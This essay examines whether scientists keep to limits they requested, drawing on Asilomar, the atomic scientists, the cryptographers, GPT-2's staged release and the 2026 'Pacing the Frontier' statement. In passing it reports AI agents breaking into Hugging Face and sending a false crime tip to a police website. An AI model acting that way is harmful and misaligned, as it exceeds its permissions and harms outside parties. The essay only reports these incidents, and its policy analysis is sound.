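Background checks and Party committees impose discipline on researchers from outside. In 1974 a group of American biologists tried to discipline themselves and their colleagues by asking for a halt to some of their own experiments. Within two years their limits had become conditions of federal funding. AI developers' staff made a related request in July 2026, asking the US government to help build ways of slowing their work. The history only partly supports the idea that people who asked for a rule, or helped to write it, obey it more readily than people who had no say.

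### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, which then copied it. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, but postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to halt experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* quotes David Baltimore, a co-signer, recalling of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all".

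Most researchers seem to have complied with the pause. Few laboratories could do the work yet, and none had a product to sell, so they gave up far less than an AI developer would in a similar pause.

In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to risk. A low-risk experiment needed only good laboratory practice, while a riskier one needed a sealed laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. They wanted a few experiments to stay off limits. The evening before the final session, lawyers warned them that an injured technician could sue, which seems to have made several of them more willing to accept strict rules.

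The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in June 1976. Each university had to set up a biohazards committee to check that its laboratories met the standard for a proposed experiment, and NIH could withdraw funding if they did not. This attached a penalty to the biologists' norm without a new law. But the guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, which could only promise to follow them.

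The people at Asilomar mostly left out those who would live with the risk, including laboratory technicians, cleaners and neighbours. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They defined the danger as bacteria escaping from a laboratory, so they produced rules about containment.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, soon demanded a say. The mayor held a public hearing on the evening NIH announced its guidelines, and the city then appointed a review board whose members included a nurse and a heating-oil dealer. Harvard and MIT scientists had to explain their experiments to the board, which met twice a week that autumn. The city might have banned the research if the board had not agreed on rules the city council would accept. The ordinance of February 1977 added a city biohazards committee and regular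 inspections to the federal guidelines. Issues in Science and Technology credits this process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The two universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the stricter rules did not drive companies away.

### Whether the biologists kept to their own rules

In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, inserted it into bacteria using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. When they realised this, they destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The public learned of the breach that September from the journal *Science*.

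Few biologists thought the uncertified carrier was dangerous, and NIH approved it later that year. People who know why a rule exists can often tell when breaking it will do no harm, so they may come to treat official approval as a formality. An AI engineer who helped write a testing standard might similarly decide that her new model doesn't need the full set of tests because it is so much like the last one.

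Several scientists who signed the 1974 letter also changed their minds. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was arguing against the pause by the time of Asilomar. When Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. NIH then relaxed its guidelines in stages. Experience has largely supported the biologists, since nobody has traced a disease outbreak to these experiments.

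The biologists accepted limits that their own advisers could revise as evidence came in, but resisted limits that only Congress could revise. A government that wants AI staff to accept a rule could therefore say in advance what evidence would lead it to loosen or tighten the rule. But it should not leave the staff to revise the rule themselves. When NIH revised its guidelines in 1978, it required at least a fifth of each local committee's members to come from outside the institution.

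### The atomic scientists

Physicists had tried to limit themselves earlier, with less success. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, but some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Some journals later held papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the silence and took it as confirmation that a bomb might be possible, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

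After the war, the physicists campaigned over who should control atomic energy. A bill drafted in the War Department in 1945 would have let serving officers help run a new atomic energy commission and exposed scientists who broke its security rules to long prison terms. J. Robert Oppenheimer at first supported it. Scientists from the wartime laboratories formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and explained the physics to members of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five civilians in charge instead.

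The scientists won civilian control but not the openness most of them wanted. The act made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and allowed the death penalty for passing secrets with intent to harm the United States. International control, which many of the scientists thought essential, never came about.

The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities investigated members of the federation and smeared several as communist sympathisers. In 1948 the committee called Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised the senators drafting the act, a weak link in atomic security. Officials had already cleared him, and they cleared him again. The campaigners had helped create a powerful state authority but could not control how later officials would use secrecy. AI staff who ask for government control take a similar risk, and they might reasonably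 ask that the same law protect critics.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Cryptographers wanted much less government control. Until the 1970s, most serious research on codes took place inside governments, especially at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line.

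The next summer an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that discussing such work at international conferences might break arms export rules. At a conference that October, Hellman presented papers his students had helped to write, because Stanford's lawyer thought a tenured professor would be easier to defend. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had invented, but withdrew it within months, after protests.

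The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to negotiate. In 1981 a group that included academics and an NSA representative recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the author would decide. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review went too far. Other researchers sent papers, and the NSA seldom objected.

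This arrangement required little of the researchers, so their cooperation does not show that they would have accepted a veto. Cryptographers trust a code only after outsiders have tried and failed to break it, so a ban on publication would have kept them from judging work the way they normally do. When the government used export controls against encryption software in the 1990s, some researchers sued and others published anyway. The government relaxed most of those controls in 2000.

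### How OpenAI held back GPT-2

AI researchers have also tried holding back their results. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. Over the next nine months it released four successively larger versions. The staged release gave others time to study the risks, but it worked only if nobody else published an equivalent model first.

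In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced the full model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released a model of the same size. OpenAI released its full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the field to examine this episode and two later attempts to control how AI researchers share their work. He concludes that the existing scientific field gives such limits "an insecure footing". Researchers gain status by publishing at conferences, and colleagues expect them to put their code and models online so that others can check the results. Authors can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from building on their ideas. A researcher who holds something back therefore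 breaks one professional norm to follow another, and cannot make anyone else do the same.

OpenAI kept GPT-3, its next model, on its own servers and let people send it requests. This limit no longer depended on other researchers' restraint, at least until a competitor built something similar. A government could also have such a model withdrawn by giving one company an order. However, the company's managers now decided who could use the model, so the limit came more from ownership than from a norm among scientists.

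### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They added that society might need time to prepare, but that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

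The statement's signatories asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules and some way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Nobody was asking for a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option.

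The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the head of AI safety at Google. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that staff of Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed. More than a hundred people joined within a day, bringing the total to 1,293, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. The software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

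Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). When asked for its view, Google was more cautious and said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

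Before the statement appeared, President Trump's June executive order had set up voluntary testing of new models, and members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But the day after the statement, the Senate Commerce Committee postponed its work on AI bills until September because the two parties could not agree, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of a package of 11 AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing.

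Amodei publicly called for slower development on 12 September, and Altman agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two days later Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump preferred the voluntary, 308-word White House Accord of 29 September.

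On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board will aim to meet by then to review compliance. These measures could reveal a dangerous model, but they do not give anyone a way to slow several developers at once.

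In October, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The White House replied that notifying the government was "not optional", according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Staff would find such a duty easier to follow if a law specified which incidents to report and how quickly.

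### Will people who ask for a rule accept it?

A researcher may sincerely want a binding rule while her company keeps working as fast as it can. Axios compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but both would do better by cooperating. With invented numbers, one company's results might look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
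|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 8 | 2 |
| Company races | 10 | 5 |

The company does better by racing whatever its rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and get 5 each instead of the 8 they would get if both slowed down. If every violation were caught, a fine of 4 for racing would lower the bottom row to 6 and 1, and slowing down would be the better choice in both columns. But if officials catch only half of violations, the expected fine is 2. A company that expects its rival to race would then get 3 by racing and 2 by slowing down, so it would race. Such a rule therefore depends on detection, which would be much more likely if employees were willing to tell officials that their company is still training at full speed.

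Experiments suggest that people are somewhat more willing to follow a rule they have chosen. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had groups play a game like this one and vote on whether to fine players who exploited a cooperative partner. In some groups, a computer overrode the vote and determined at random whether the fine applied. Players cooperated more under the fine when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

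In an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006), participants could contribute to a common fund. A small fine for contributing too little had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but raised contributions considerably more when the participants had voted for it. A large fine raised contributions either way. If AI staff respond similarly, having a say in the rules would matter most for conduct that officials struggle to detect and punish, such as keeping quiet about a fault.

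Workplace evidence is less consistent. In 1948 Lester Coch and John French reported that workers in an American pyjama factory adapted faster to new methods when they had helped plan the change. When French and two colleagues tried something similar in a Norwegian shoe factory, participation made no clear difference to output.

The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not vote on a rule or see a draft of one. They could agree that tools for slowing AI should exist while disagreeing about when to use them, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree with each other. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI developer Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". He may well be right, but anyone who later dislikes a rule can call it a bad implementation.

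The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026, when Anthropic obeyed a government order while disputing it. Amodei had already called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But Anthropic also faced legal penalties, so this one case cannot show what its staff would have done without them.

Researchers could test whether helping to write a rule makes staff more likely to follow it by adding a step to the withdrawal drills proposed earlier. They would randomly choose some teams to help officials write the duty to report unlisted copies of a model, and have an official give the other teams the same text. If the teams that helped write the rule volunteered the hidden copy more often, their role in writing it would be the likely reason, since the wording and penalties would be the same for both groups.

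### Do insiders write rules to suit themselves?

Sceptics suspect that developers ask for regulation because they expect to write it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A large developer can afford auditors more easily than a small one. The FRONTIER Act would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, so the companies would have fewer legislatures to persuade. Developers also give up very little now by supporting a slowdown at some unspecified future date.

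OpenAI's leaders also give mixed signals. Altman has backed a slower pace, but Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, has given large sums to a political group that tries to weaken state regulation.

Voluntary codes give sceptics more evidence. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry created after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. At the time the programme had no real penalties, and its members reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined to hide behind better ones.

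Self-interest does not explain everything, though, because a real slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares that many signatories own, and most signatories are not executives who would negotiate the rules. Several also wanted more than a future option. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote on the statement's website that companies should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

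Regulators need insiders' help to write workable rules. Officials who banned "training" without consulting engineers might block a harmless repair or miss a new method that does the same job under another name. The biologists at Asilomar knew which bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, which the Cambridge board could not have worked out alone.

The board's advantage was that it could say no without the scientists' permission. The Accord gives no outsider that power, since the companies hire the auditors and their own boards review the results. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that this was "no substitute for hard law". A legislature could ask AI staff for a first draft, publish their advice, and let a public body that includes people with no stake in the companies decide what to change. Some engineers would feel less attached to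 the amended rule than to their own draft, so officials should explain the amendments to the people who must carry them out.
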